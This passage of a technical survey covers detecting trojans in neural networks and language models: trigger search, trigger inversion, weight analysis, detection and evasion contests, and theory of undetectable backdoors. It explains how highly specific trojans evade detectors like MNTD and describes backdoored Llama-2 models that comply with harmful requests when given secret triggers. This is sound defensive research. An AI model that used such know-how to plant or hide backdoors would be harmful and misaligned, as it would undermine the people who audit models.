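When nothing is added to the input, the false trigger rate measures false activations on clean inputs and belongs with clean accuracy. The other rates all measure specificity, but against different wrong triggers. Raghuram and colleagues' first trojan would have a false trigger rate of 20.94% with "seriously" as the wrong trigger and 97.48% with "tell me earnestly". Al Nahian and colleagues used other words as wrong triggers, while Yang and colleagues used parts of the trigger, so we can't conclude that the robot planner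 with a rate of 1.6% is more specific than Yang and colleagues' most specific classifier, with a rate of 4.11%. The classifier also has only two labels, so its ordinary mistakes count as activations, whereas a robot planner is unlikely to produce the attacker's plan by mistake.

Comparisons between text and image models are weaker still. Qiu and colleagues' exclusivity score for a patch depends on the largest pixel change that still works, whereas Yang and colleagues' FTR is an average over a few chosen phrases. Raghuram and colleagues say that partial triggers tend to be quite effective in image networks, unlike in their language models. But one word of a three-word trigger is not equivalent to a third of a sticker, and some of Yang and colleagues' partial sentences worked almost as well as the full sentence.

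The closest thing to a direct comparison of image and text triggers comes from models that take both a picture and text. Huang and colleagues gave them a trigger with two parts, a red patch in the middle of the picture and the word "perhaps" in the instruction. The false trigger rate was near 0% for the patch alone but sometimes exceeded 60% for the word alone. They suggest that a meaningful word affects a language model more strongly than a plain red square does. Since both parts belonged to the same trojan, the result shows that these models relied mainly on the word. A different patch or a rarer word might have reversed the result, so it doesn't show that text trojans are generally less specific than image trojans.

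## How trying out triggers finds a trojan with low specificity

If a trojan responds to many wrong triggers, a defender can find it by guessing. Suppose the defender draws triggers at random from some set, and a fraction q of that set activates the trojan. The chance that n draws include at least one working trigger is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If a fraction q of possible triggers activate the trojan, a defender who tries n random triggers has a 1 − (1 − q)^n chance of finding at least one that works. With q = 1% and n = 300, that chance is about 95%. Reaching 95% takes roughly 3/q tries, so a trojan that responds to one trigger in 1,000 takes about 3,000. The defender doesn't need to find the attacker's own trigger, because any trigger that works exposes the trojan.

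In an all-to-one attack, a working trigger makes the model give pictures of many classes the same label. The defender can therefore put each candidate trigger on, say, 20 clean pictures of different classes and look for triggers that give most of them one label. A single mislabelled picture isn't enough, since a sticker can confuse a clean model too. Testing 300 triggers this way requires running the model 6,000 times, which takes little compute for an image classifier.

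The fraction q depends on the set the triggers come from. In the CIFAR-10 trojan that Feng and colleagues tested, nearly any pattern from the trigger's own narrow family would have exposed the trojan, while patterns from outside that family had almost no effect.

### A detector that uses random triggers

One of the three detectors that Mazeika and colleagues used to score entries in the Trojan Detection Challenge works by trying random triggers. Chinese reading notes on their accompanying paper, posted under the paper's own title, *HOW HARD IS TROJAN DETECTION IN DNNS?*, give the idea in a sentence. Spelled out, the steps are:

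1. Draw random triggers of the kind the attacker uses.
2. Insert them into clean pictures.
3. Run the network and record the probability it gives to every label.
4. Average these probabilities over all the pictures.
5. Calculate the entropy of the average, and treat a low value as suspicious.

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the labels. If p̄_k is the average probability of label k, the entropy is

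H = −Σ p̄_k · ln p̄_k

Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the network is always confident. If no random trigger works, each label gets an average probability of 10%, and the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). If 30% of the triggers work, the target label gets all the probability on 30% of the pictures and an average of 10% on the rest, so its overall average is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%. The other nine labels average 7% each, and the entropy falls to 2.04 nats.

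| Random triggers that work | Average probability of the target label | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2.303 |
| 1% | 10.9% | 2.302 |
| 10% | 19% | 2.266 |
| 30% | 37% | 2.043 |
| 85% | 86.5% | 0.692 |

The method has to average the network's outputs across pictures before computing the entropy, because a confident network has an entropy near zero on every single picture, whether or not it has a trojan. Only the average shows whether the network gives most pictures the same label.

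But averaging also makes the effect of a few working triggers hard to see. If 1% of triggers work, the entropy falls by less than 0.001, although 300 draws would very likely include a working trigger. A defender could avoid this by calculating a separate entropy for each trigger, using enough pictures from all classes. The entropy would then be close to 0 for the few working triggers and close to 2.30 for the others.

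In practice, clean networks don't score exactly 2.30, because some classes may have more pictures than others and a random patch may push even a clean network towards one label. The defender therefore has to run the same test on clean networks to learn which scores are normal. If 95 out of 100 clean networks score above 2.25, a threshold of 2.25 wrongly flags about 5% of clean networks. With that threshold, the defender would catch the trojan in the table that responds to 30% of triggers but miss the one that responds to 10%.

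The highest AUROC among the competition's three detectors was 94.1% against standard trojans, so the detector based on random triggers scored at most that. According to the reading notes, the defender in these experiments knows the distribution of the attacker's triggers. This assumption favors the defender, who would otherwise have to guess which set of triggers to draw from.

### Trigger inversion

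When triggers are drawn at random, a failed one doesn't help the defender choose the next. But a defender who has the whole model can calculate how to change each pixel of a trial trigger to make a given label more likely. Trigger inversion starts from an arbitrary pattern and repeatedly adjusts it in this way until it makes the model output that label.

The best-known method comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*. They reasoned that a trojan creates a shortcut. To make a clean model call every picture a cat, one would normally have to change a lot of pixels. If "cat" is the target label of a trojan, a change no larger than the trigger is enough. Their method therefore looks for the smallest working trigger for each label in turn. In the notation used for triggers above, where w is the weight of the trigger at each pixel, it minimises

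average of ℓ(f(h(x, t)), y_k) + λ · Σ w

over both the pattern t and the weights w. The first term is the classification loss, which falls as the model becomes more confident that the triggered pictures belong to label y_k. The second is the size of the trigger, and λ sets how much size matters. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the trigger still worked on more than 99% of clean pictures.

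The search produces one trigger size s for each label. To decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small, the method calculates an anomaly index:

index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a label if its trigger is smaller than the median size and its index is above 2.

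Suppose the ten labels of a model need triggers of 12, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 85 pixels. The median is 71 and the MAD is 7, so the label that needs 12 pixels has an index of 59 / (1.4826 × 7), or 5.7. The label that needs 60 has an index of 1.1, which is unremarkable.

Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned models. All had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The test was small, and it included only five different clean models because two of the trojaned models started from the same network. The threshold would also flag some clean models by chance. If the sizes in a clean model followed a bell curve, each label would have about a 2.3% chance of falling far enough below the median to be flagged, so about one in five clean models with ten labels would have at least one flagged label.

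The recovered triggers were smaller than the attackers' own.

| Model | Attacker's trigger (pixels) | Recovered trigger (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces from YouTube | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces of public figures | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.2 |

All six recovered triggers nevertheless succeeded on more than 97.5% of pictures. In the first four models, they appeared in the same place as the real trigger and looked roughly like it, with some pixels missing or in the wrong colour. In the last two, they appeared elsewhere and looked different. The attack on those two models builds a trigger that strongly activates particular neurons. Wang and colleagues think this inevitably affects other neurons too, so a wider range of triggers works.

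A search that can change any pixel might find a pattern that fools the model for reasons unrelated to the trojan. To check for this, Wang and colleagues looked at the neurons that responded most to the attacker's trigger. In the model with the square trigger, the average activation of these neurons was 2.14 on clean pictures, 8.10 with the recovered trigger and 17.11 with the real one. The recovered trigger therefore worked through the same neurons as the real one, though it activated them less strongly.

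Neural Cleanse can find a trojan much more easily if the trojan also responds to altered triggers, though the method doesn't strictly require this low specificity, since the attacker's own trigger is also a small pattern that works. Reese and colleagues describe one team's finding that a trojaned model's output often changes little when someone slightly alters a triggered input. A search that gets close to the trigger therefore already produces an effect and can improve on it, whereas if only the exact pattern worked, a near miss would look like any other failure.

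The search takes longer when a model has more labels. On the YouTube model, which recognises 1,283 people, it took 14.6 seconds per label and 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping each search early and finishing only the most suspicious ones. The search takes even longer for models that locate and name several objects in one picture, because it must also consider many positions. According to Reese and colleagues, existing scanners needed about 50 hours for one such model, while a TrojAI round allowed ten minutes.

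Even so, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger.

### A whole region of working triggers

Neural Cleanse returns one trigger per label. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) noticed that this trigger could change a lot from one run to the next. They had trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a single 3×3-pixel trigger and repeated the search from different random starting points. The recovered triggers formed a continuous set, and many had a higher ASR than the original trigger.

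To map this set, they trained a second, small network, called a generator, that turns random numbers into triggers. Its training minimises

max(0, β − F) − α · I

where F is the average probability that the classifier gives to the target label when the generated triggers are present, and I estimates how varied the triggers are. The first term disappears once F reaches the chosen level β. After that, the generator can lower its loss only by producing more varied triggers, so it spreads out over the patterns that work. The constant α sets the balance between strength and variety. With β = 0.9, the generator covers a core of very strong triggers, and with β = 0.5 it covers a wider set that includes weaker ones.

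Qiao and colleagues tested this on black-and-white patterns. Nine pixels can be coloured black or white in 2⁹ = 512 ways, but many of these are rotations, reflections or negatives of one another, which leaves 51 distinct patterns. They trained a trojaned model for each pattern and ran the generator for all ten labels. In every model, the generated triggers had an average ASR above 94.3% for the true target label and below 5.8% for the other labels, so a defender could easily tell which label was the target.

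The working triggers didn't always resemble the original. A model trained on a checkerboard pattern also responded to the checkerboard with black and white swapped, and to some patterns in between. An attacker who tested only small changes to the checkerboard would have missed this.

Attempts to remove the trojans also show that a model can stop responding to one working trigger and still respond to another. Qiao and colleagues retrained each model to label pictures correctly despite a recovered trigger, then measured the ASR of the original trigger. It was between 2.4% and 51.4% when they used a single recovered trigger, and between 1.2% and 5.9% when they used many triggers from the generator.

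These results don't give the fraction q, however. A 3×3 patch in full colour has 27 values, each with 256 levels, so there are about 10⁶⁵ possible patches. Even if billions of them worked, they would be far too rare to find by random draws. Qiao and colleagues consider brute-force testing impractical for this reason, although a defender could try all 512 black-and-white patches. They also assume that the defender knows the trigger's size, which a buyer of a model usually would not.

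### Searching among realistic images

A search over raw pixels can end in noise that fools clean models as well as trojaned ones. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, try to avoid this by letting an image generator propose the triggers. They use a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of the noise at each step. At every step, their method nudges the emerging picture in the direction that raises

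log [f(target label) / f(source label)]

where f(·) is the probability that the suspect classifier gives to a label. The source label is the class of the pictures that the trigger is supposed to change. Because the generator has learned to make realistic pictures, it considers far fewer patterns than a search over all pixels would. The method also adds some random noise at each step, which disrupts fragile patterns that work only if every pixel is exactly right. It accepts the finished pattern if the classifier assigns it to the target label with a probability of at least 95%, and otherwise tries again, up to five times.

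The method then adds the pattern to other pictures from the source class. The suspicion score for that pair of labels is the average probability of the target label minus that of the source label. For example, if the averages are 90% for the target label and 5% for the source label, the score is 0.85. The model's score is the highest score over all pairs of labels. Mirzaei and colleagues call the method "data-free" because generating the pattern needs no clean pictures, but calculating the score does need them.

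The DISTIL paper compares DISTIL with eleven other methods. The table shows average accuracies, calculated from the paper's published figures, for three of the twelve. K-Arm builds on Neural Cleanse and concentrates its search on the most promising labels. The BackdoorBench figures cover eleven attacks on three datasets, and the TrojAI classifier figures cover six rounds of the programme.

| Test models | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | DISTIL |
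|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench classifiers | 58.8% | 61.9% | 88.5% |
| TrojAI classifiers | 63.9% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| TrojAI object detectors | 51.1% | 46.3% | 63.7% |

DISTIL's lead is large on BackdoorBench but small on the TrojAI classifiers, where K-Arm did better in three of the six rounds. Mirzaei and colleagues point out that the TrojAI triggers are mostly patches, while BackdoorBench includes many other kinds. K-Arm looks for small patches, so it does well on those and much worse on other triggers.

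The image generator itself seems to matter. In the last TrojAI round, Mirzaei and colleagues' method was 57.4% accurate when it had clean pictures and optimised pixels directly, and 83.9% accurate when it had clean pictures and used the generator.

Neural Cleanse looks much weaker here than in its own paper, where it classified every model correctly. Part of the reason is that Wang and colleagues tested only patches and watermarks. Mirzaei and colleagues measured its accuracy at 76.4% on patch trojans in CIFAR-10 classifiers and 65.2% on blended ones. But *HOW HARD IS TROJAN DETECTION IN DNNS?* reports that Neural Cleanse detected blended trojans very well, although it is meant for patches. The two studies used different networks and triggers, so a method's score on one collection of trojans is a poor guide to its score on another.

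### Where guessing stops working

All these methods depend on an assumption about the trigger. Some attacks use a slight bend in the whole picture as a trigger, which a defender who draws random patches will never draw. In that case q is effectively zero, and more draws don't help. If none of 3,000 draws works, the defender can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 triggers from the set sampled work, but can't conclude anything about other kinds of trigger.

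Even if the defender guesses the right kind of text trigger, the number of possible triggers is a problem. If a language model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possible three-token strings. At 1,000 strings per second, trying them all would take more than 30,000 years. Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

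A defender needs far fewer tries when the trojan has low specificity. If one of the trigger's three tokens sets off the trojan by itself, as "frankly" did in one of Huang and colleagues' models, the defender only has to find a string that contains that token. About three in every 100,000 random three-token strings do, so a 95% chance of success takes around 100,000 tries instead of 10¹⁵.

For text classifiers, trigger inversion can also use partial matches. PICCOLO, a method that Reese and colleagues describe, replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Probabilities can change gradually, so the search can use the same kind of calculation as with pixels. The search usually doesn't recover the exact trigger, and the words it finds may not have a high ASR. PICCOLO therefore checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to any one of them. On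 3,839 models, about half of them trojaned, its AUROC was around 90%.

A puzzle that the trading firm Jane Street set in 2026 illustrates how hard the search is with large language models. Participants had to find the triggers of a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters and three models with 671 billion each. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the organisers later said that this trojan was broader than they had intended and often responded to any mention of pi. About 15 people found it. Three people found the full trigger of the first large model, which was the starting position of a Game of Life board. Nobody fully identified the other two triggers.

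*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the participant zxsimon, lists sending random prompts to the large models among the ideas that didn't work. In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, another participant also had no success with prompting, but made progress on some of the models by examining their internals. The breadth of the warm-up trojan probably helped people find it. But the warm-up model was also about a hundred times smaller, so the puzzle can't show how much of the difference in difficulty was due to specificity.

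A defender can also draw candidate triggers from a better set than all possible strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, for example, takes its candidates from text that the suspect model produces. Ranking such texts can help when few of them are relevant. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, a score based on differences between the suspect model and a retrained copy ranked the one text related to the Harry Potter trojan second out of 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers. That text would have given the defender a useful hint, but not a working trigger.

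### The 2024 jailbreak competition

A 2024 competition shows what can make a search through text feasible. Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) trained five versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to refuse harmful requests. Each version also contained a trojan that made it comply if a secret string followed the request. For each model, participants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible. A separate model, called a reward model, scored the answers, and more harmful answers got lower scores.

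The vocabulary had about 32,000 tokens, so there were more than 10²² possible strings even at the minimum length. The winning team reduced this number by comparing the five models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model stores for each token. All five models had started from the same original, and each had seen its own trigger very often in training. The team therefore expected the embeddings of each model's trigger tokens to have changed more than its other embeddings.

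For each pair of models, they took the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most. They kept only the tokens that appeared in all four lists involving the model they were studying. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 50 candidates, there are 50⁵, or about 310 million, possible strings of five tokens.

Instead of trying every possible string, the team started with a random one, replaced one token at a time, and kept each change that lowered the score. This can succeed only if a partly correct string already has some effect. If the trojans had responded only to the complete trigger, replacing one token would almost never have changed the score, and the team would have had to guess at random.

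Before the competition, Rando and colleagues measured the effect of five random strings on each model. The last column gives the drop in score that these strings caused as a share of the drop that the real trigger caused.

| Model | No trigger | Real trigger | Random strings (average) | Share of the real trigger's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.78 | −12.09 | −0.50 | 22% |
| 2 | 2.56 | −6.12 | 2.38 | 2% |
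| 3 | 2.00 | −5.62 | 0.59 | 19% |
| 4 | 3.33 | −5.11 | 0.80 | 30% |
| 5 | 1.88 | −7.44 | 0.93 | 10% |

Models 1 and 4 seem much less specific than model 2. One team submitted a string that looks like a joke about one of its members. It had about 45% of the real trigger's effect on model 1 but almost none on model 2. There are no figures for a clean model, though, and strange text at the end of a request may weaken a clean model's refusals too.

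For model 4, the winners found a string that shared no token with the real trigger but produced more harmful answers, with a score of −7.09 against the trigger's −5.18. They had searched for tokens that made the model's usual refusal less likely, so here too it is unclear whether the string set off the trojan or was just a good jailbreak.

The runner-up found the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark in "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". The embeddings clearly indicated only four pieces of the second trigger, "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", and the runner-up guessed the rest. The organisers had helped by announcing that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

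Rando and colleagues warn that a real defender is unlikely to have several sibling models with different trojans to compare. They also poisoned 25% of the training data to make the trojans strong, though earlier work had found that 5% was enough. Fewer poisoned examples might leave smaller traces in the embeddings.

A scanner can also search for the target output instead of the trigger, which avoids the enormous number of possible triggers. BAIT, which won TrojAI's language-model rounds, does this. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence learns to continue that sentence once it has begun, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore appends each token in the vocabulary to ordinary prompts, as a possible first word of the target, so it needs only as many starting points as there are tokens. It flags the model if the continuation has the same words and high probability whatever the prompt.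 Reese and colleagues report an average AUROC of 98% on 125 models, against 61% for methods that searched for the trigger and the output together. But all of those trojans produced a fixed text. A trojan that makes a model switch to German or comply with harmful requests has no target sentence for BAIT to find.

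## Whether high specificity makes a trojan hard to detect

High specificity should make a trojan harder to detect, both by guessing triggers and by trigger inversion. If a trojan responds only to its exact trigger, a defender's guesses will almost never activate it, and triggers that are close to the exact one no longer help guide the inversion. Qiu and colleagues, who defined exclusivity, found that older attacks generally evaded more detectors once their exclusivity was raised.

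Reese and colleagues describe a theoretical argument from one of the TrojAI teams that supports the same conclusion. The team measured the distance between a model's normal task and the task it performs once it has a trojan. If the trigger still works after small changes, the trojan affects more inputs and the distance grows. This argument concerns only the model's outputs, but a detector can also read the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which may differ from a clean model's even if the outputs almost never do.

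### A contest in evading detectors

In one part of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants built trojaned networks to evade the organisers' detectors. Each entry consisted of 200 networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Mazeika and colleagues specified the trigger and target label for every network and required an ASR above 97%. They then measured how well three detectors could tell these networks from clean ones. An entry's score was the highest AUROC that any of the three detectors achieved, and the entry with the lowest score won.

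One detector looked only at clean accuracy, and another tried random triggers. The third was MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), a classifier that takes other networks as its input. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, describe how it works:

1. The defender trains many networks for the suspect model's task, some clean and some with trojans of many different kinds.
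2. The defender runs a few queries through each network and records the outputs.
3. A classifier learns to tell from these outputs whether a network has a trojan. The same training also adjusts the queries, so that the outputs become as informative as possible.
4. The defender sends the finished queries to the suspect model and passes its outputs to the classifier.

MNTD had an average AUROC of 97% with only ten queries and a clean dataset 2% of the size of the suspect model's training set. Xu and colleagues also built a version that picks part of the classifier at random just before use, so that an attacker can't prepare for it. That version scored about 90% against attackers who otherwise knew the whole system.

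MNTD had a further advantage in the challenge because Mazeika and colleagues trained it on some of each entry's networks and tested it on the rest. Its training data therefore included the same kind of trojan it was tested on.

| Trojans | Highest AUROC among the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Standard trojans | 94.1% |
| The organisers' harder trojans | 73.9% |
| Third place (team HRI) | 54.2% |
| Second place (team NJUST) | 52.6% |
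| First place (Di Tang) | 49.3% |

The organisers' harder trojans were highly specific, but the networks containing them also resembled clean networks in other ways. We therefore can't conclude that specificity alone caused the drop from 94.1% to 73.9%.

Chance could explain the differences between the top three entries, because an AUROC near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points with 200 trojaned and 200 clean networks. All three did far better than the organisers' own trojans.

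### Why a score below 50% was a mistake

Mazeika and colleagues had not foreseen that their scoring rule would reward entrants for pushing a detector's AUROC below 50%, although reversing the detector's scores would then make it useful. Suppose an entry gets AUROCs of 20% from the accuracy detector, 45% from the random-trigger detector and 49% from MNTD. Its official score is the highest of the three, 49%, which looks like perfect concealment. But a defender who reversed the accuracy detector's scores would get an AUROC of 80%. A better rule would replace any AUROC below 50% with 100% minus that AUROC, which would give this entry a score of 80%.

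For the accuracy detector, an AUROC well below 50% means that the trojaned networks are usually more accurate than the clean ones. For the random-trigger detector, it means that random triggers push the trojaned networks towards a single label less than they push the clean ones. A trojan can be specific enough to raise suspicion, because clean networks respond a little to odd patches and a network that responds less stands out.

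Mazeika and colleagues found that all the winning entries were harder to detect than their own trojans, even after allowing for the flaw. The flaw also doesn't explain the result for MNTD, which is trained on labelled examples and so learns whether a given pattern indicates a trojan or a clean network. The winning entries reduced MNTD's detection performance to chance, and the organisers believed that nobody had completely evaded it under such conditions before.

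MNTD's failure is what one would expect with a very specific trojan, because MNTD examines only a network's outputs on a few queries. If the trojan changes nothing unless its own trigger is present, those outputs will be the same as they would be without the trojan, unless a query happens to come close to the trigger, which is unlikely.

### New detectors for the same trojans

For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 more digit networks and put trojans in half of them using the method of the runner-up, NJUST. Teams then competed to detect these trojans. A separate detection contest used 3,000 networks for four image datasets, also half trojaned. The organisers used their own trojans for this contest and had deliberately made them specific.

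The table compares the best entrants with three existing detectors. ABS, like Neural Cleanse, examines the whole model, but it stimulates neurons artificially and looks for unusual effects on the output.

| Contest | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | ABS | Best entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection contest | 73.7% | 63.4% | 62.9% | 99.98% |
| Final round | 60.3% | 49.8% | 49.0% | 100% |

Two teams reached 100% in the final round, including Di Tang, who had also won the evasion contest. Other methods perfectly detected the trojans that MNTD and ABS could not distinguish from clean networks at all. Evading the known detectors therefore doesn't show that a trojan is undetectable.

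In both contests, a winning team analyzed the weights directly. Exness, which won the detection contest, trained a simple model on summary statistics of each layer's weights. This worked well for three of the four image datasets. The team also used trigger inversion. IUB, the other team with a perfect score in the final round, gave the weights to a classifier designed for time series. Mazeika and colleagues were surprised that analyzing the weights worked so well, because a network has far more weights than a picture has pixels. They suggest that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights.

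In the other contests, detecting a specific trojan was much easier than finding its trigger. The best team named the target label correctly for 98.6% of trojaned networks, but when teams had to mark where the trigger patch goes, the best score was only 28.4%. That score is the area shared by the marked region and the true patch, divided by the total area they cover. A marked region the same size as the patch would score 28.4% if it covered about 44% of the patch. High specificity may therefore make the trigger hard to find without making the trojan hard to detect.

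Entrants in the detection contest received 1,000 labelled networks made in the same way as the ones they had to classify. A buyer of a single model would not have this help. Most of the winning teams also used different methods for different datasets, so a near-perfect score doesn't mean that one detector worked on all of them.

### What a trojan changes in the weights

A trojan that responds only to its true trigger could still show up in the network's weights. In an all-to-one attack, the trigger must make the target label win for pictures of every class, so the last layer, which scores the labels, must map a much wider range of internal representations to that label than to the others. Reese and colleagues report that in many common network designs this leads to unusually large positive weights for the target label.

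A defender can add up the last-layer weights for each label and check whether one sum is an outlier. Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the largest sum and its nearest neighbour by the full range of the sums. If six labels have sums of 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 and 5.0, then Q = 2.4/3.0 = 0.8, which suggests that the last label is an outlier. If the largest sum were 2.8, Q would be only 0.25. The spread of the sums in clean networks depends on the design and the dataset, so choosing a good threshold requires other models for comparison.

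Trojans can also leave traces in a network's weights that are harder to explain. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average size of the weights separated trojaned from clean models no better than chance in a set of TrojAI image classifiers. They note that one might expect a trojaned network to have larger weights overall, because it must react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that received a separate size for each layer's weights did better and was right 64% of the time, although nobody could say why.

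Their own detector is a linear classifier that uses individual weights. It selects up to 1,000 weights that each help to tell known trojaned models from known clean ones, and combines them into

P(trojan) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a · v + b)))

where v is the list of selected weights, and a and b are numbers learned from the known models.

Networks are hard to compare weight by weight because the same weight may do different jobs in different networks. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the network's list of weights but not its outputs, and two networks trained from random starting points will almost never have their neurons in the same order. Huster and colleagues sort the weights within each block by size, which loses the position of each weight but makes the networks comparable. For example, the lists (0.3, −0.1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1,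 0.3, 0.5).

They tested this on the labelled networks from the challenge's detection contest. The trojans in these networks are specific by design, so the results are direct evidence on whether specificity makes a trojan hard to detect.

| Networks | AUROC without sorting | AUROC with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 54% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% |
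| German traffic signs | 44% | 90% |

The detector never runs the network or tries a trigger. It generally needs about 50 labelled models with the same design as the suspect one.

### Where reading the weights fails

The TrojAI programme tested weight analysis on a wider range of models. Reese and colleagues report AUROCs from 72% to 99% over seven rounds for a method that, like the Exness entry, uses summary statistics of the weights. The table shows the four rounds on which Huster and colleagues also published results, along with the best competing method they list.

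| Round | Task | Weight statistics | Linear weight classifier | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Object detection | 75% | 52% | 93% |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | Question answering | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 95% | 89% | 100% |

In round 13, the models used to train and test the detectors came from different distributions and had different triggers. The linear classifier did no better than chance, and the only method with an AUROC above 80% used a form of trigger inversion. A weight classifier learns what trojans look like in its training models, and what it learns may not carry over to other models.

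High specificity sometimes makes a trojan hard to detect. In a smaller experiment with pictures of clothing, Huster and colleagues trained the sorted version on networks with one type of trigger and tested it on networks with another, and the AUROC was between 83% and 100%.

Large models are a second problem. Reese and colleagues found that for one dataset and trigger type, detection became less accurate as the models grew. They reason that a small network has to change its weights noticeably to include a trojan, whereas a large one can spread the change over many weights. They also warn that a shortage of training examples may have contributed, because the detector needs more examples when a model has more weights to analyse, and it was not given more.

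Weight detectors can also mistake an unusual training method for a trojan. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports a score, calculated from a language model's weights, that flagged every trojaned model in the study. But two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step) scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. The study had measured false alarms only on models trained in a single way, so it recommends an adjusted version of the score.

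Finally, weight analysis gives a probability that a model has a trojan but doesn't produce a trigger, which the model's owner may want as proof. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models by their weights and then using trigger inversion to confirm the suspicious ones. For a highly specific trojan, trigger inversion may fail even though the screening was right.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

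A defender who updates a trusted model can compare the new version with the old one, which is a better reference than a collection of other people's networks. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) makes this comparison when the update may have used poisoned data. Its method, MIST, uses values that the network calculates internally rather than the weights themselves. It runs clean pictures through both versions and makes a histogram of the values in a late layer for each class. The differences between the two sets of histograms form a list x, with one number per class.

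To learn what a harmless update looks like, MIST trains and updates 15 clean models first. If μ is the average of their lists and Σ describes how the numbers vary together, the suspect update gets the score

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

MIST's score is a squared distance that gives less weight to changes that harmless updates often cause. With ten classes, MIST flags an update if its score is above about 29.6. Only one harmless update in 1,000 should exceed this limit if the differences follow a bell curve.

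Pasini and colleagues tested eight attacks on four image datasets. After one update, MIST was 95% accurate on average. The best competing method, FeatuRE, which searches for triggers in the network's internal representation, was 75% accurate. After a further clean update, MIST's accuracy was 89%.

For four of the attacks, Qiu and colleagues had measured exclusivity on CIFAR-10, using their own networks. The table lists those figures beside the number of trojaned CIFAR-10 networks, out of ten, that each detector caught.

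| Attack | Exclusivity | Neural Cleanse | FeatuRE | MIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.00% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Blended | 0.99% | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Input-aware | 6.18% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ISSBA | 21.98% | 9 | 1 | 10 |

FeatuRE missed nearly all the ISSBA trojans, which have the highest exclusivity of the four attacks. But Neural Cleanse caught nine of them and only five of the much less exclusive blended trojans. Neural Cleanse also wrongly flagged three of ten clean networks, while the other two methods flagged none. Exclusivity therefore doesn't predict which of these trojans a trigger search will miss. However, all four attacks have low exclusivity, so the table doesn't cover trojans with exclusivity near 100%.

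MIST caught all forty, using test pictures that contained no triggers. It did worse on a dataset of celebrity faces, where it was 86% accurate and missed half of the trojans whose trigger is a slight warping of the picture. These attacks were also designed before MIST existed. The lesson of the challenge applies in this direction too, because a detector that catches every known trojan may still miss one made by someone who has studied the detector.

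### Trojans that no efficient detector can find

Attackers and defenders could in principle keep countering each other forever, so some theorists have asked whether a trojan can be hidden from every possible detector. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could build in a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount, then sell this service to applicants.

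In their definition, the dishonest trainer produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. The classifier has two labels, +1 and −1. With the key, the trainer can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The trojan is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained classifier with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Every efficient detector would therefore have an AUROC of practically 50%.

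The definition has two versions. In black-box undetectability, the detector can only send inputs to the classifier and look at the outputs. In white-box undetectability, it receives the complete network, including the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues also call a trojan non-replicable if seeing even many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key make a new one. They prove such trojans exist, but their two main constructions have different strengths.

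| | Signature construction | Random-features construction |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Applies to | Any training method | One method for networks with a single hidden layer |
| Black-box undetectable | Yes | Yes |
| White-box undetectable | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Non-replicable | Yes | No |

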